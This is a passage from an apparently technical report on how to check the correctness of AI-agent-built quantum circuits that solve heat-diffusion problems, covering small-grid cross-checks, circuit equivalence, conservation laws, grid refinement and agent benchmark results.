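The platform can solve a small version of the problem, on a grid with few cells, using both the quantum circuit and an ordinary equation solver. Comparing the two results catches most faults in the circuit, provided the small version uses every part of the circuit. The circuit for metal divided into two cells has no controlled-NOT gates for relabeling cells, so a mistake in those gates appears only with four cells or more. The solver should come from a separate program. Like the Taylor program's check, this comparison can't reveal a mistake that both calculations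 share, such as a wrong equation.

To check whether two circuits are equivalent, a simulator can run one forward and then the other backward. If they are equivalent, every starting state returns to itself, apart from an overall phase that has no effect. This check is useful for confirming that software hasn't changed what a circuit does while adapting it to a particular quantum machine. For a new problem, it requires a trusted circuit to compare against. Slim and colleagues cite methods that use compressed representations or logic solvers, which can avoid storing the full matrices.

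A strict comparison can reject a correct circuit. In an extreme example, two circuits each entangle a pair of qubits. One applies a Hadamard gate to qubit 0 and then a controlled-NOT from qubit 0 to qubit 1, and the other exchanges the qubits' roles. Both produce the same state when they start from 00. But QuanBench's process fidelity, which compares circuits over all possible starting states, is exactly zero for these two. The right comparison depends on whether the circuit will always start from the same state.

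In an insulated rod, the total heat must stay the same, and no point can become hotter than the hottest point at the start. An engineer can check both without knowing anything about qubits. However, a quantum machine may return only the ratios between temperatures. The user then needs the known total to recover the actual values, as in the two-cell example, and can't also use it as a check. Checking conservation also won't catch a wrong material constant, because heat that spreads at twice the correct speed is still conserved.

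**Grid refinement.** If a program solves its equation correctly, its answer should settle down as the grid gets finer. Take a rod of length 1 with its ends at zero degrees and α equal to 1. The usual grid formula gives these decay rates for the slowest pattern of heat:

| Grid spacing | Decay rate | Change from previous grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9.373 | |
| 1/8 | 9.743 | 0.371 |
| 1/16 | 9.838 | 0.095 |

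Each change should be about a quarter of the one before, and here the second is 0.25 times the first. The rates are approaching the exact value, π², or about 9.870. If the changes shrink by only half each time, a problem such as a misplaced boundary may be adding a larger error. With Schrödingerization, the user should refine the grid for p separately, because it has its own error. Refinement can't detect a wrong equation, because the solution to a wrong equation also converges.

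These checks are good at finding calculation mistakes but poor at finding a misread problem. A specification file like the one Pasqal's agent writes would help catch misreadings if it included the equation in words, the material constants with their units, the starting temperatures, and what happens at each surface. Engineers can also try cases whose outcome they know. For example, an engine block with no coolant flow and no heat loss should never cool down. If it cools in the simulation, the agent has probably set a boundary condition wrongly, and the user can discover this without looking at the gates.

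As language models improve, their mistakes become harder to see. Seefried and colleagues checked the syntax of 2,650 programs written by GPT-6 Astra. All were valid Python, but a substantial share failed the tests.

### Does a fixed library lower the risk?

Version 1.0 of UnitaryLab already combined Schrödingerization with quantum algorithms for linear algebra and optimization, according to 雍. A library like this makes wrongly placed gates less likely. It also makes testing more worthwhile, because every user benefits when the developers check one circuit builder thoroughly, though any bug they miss also affects every user.

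ORBIT-Q gives some evidence that an agent's success depends heavily on the software available to it. The same agent solved 10 of the 12 tasks with TensorCircuit-NG, 8 with PennyLane and 4 with each of two other packages. Zhang and Chen attribute the gap partly to missing features in the other packages and partly to how easily an agent can find the right commands. The package with the best result was their own, so an independent repetition would be useful.

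But a fixed library mainly helps with known algorithms, which models already handle comparatively well. It lowers the risk of a faulty circuit much more than the risk of a wrong answer, because the agent still has to choose the equation, the boundary conditions, the grid and the algorithm. If the agent enters the wrong value of α, for example, even a well-tested heat solver will solve the problem for a different metal.

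None of the benchmarks in the table lists differential equations as a task category, so UnitaryLab 2.0 still needs its own test, with a fairly large set of problems. If the platform solved 80 out of 100, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Even with the 151 tasks in the harder Qiskit set, Seefried and colleagues couldn't reliably separate the two best models, whose scores differed by almost six points.
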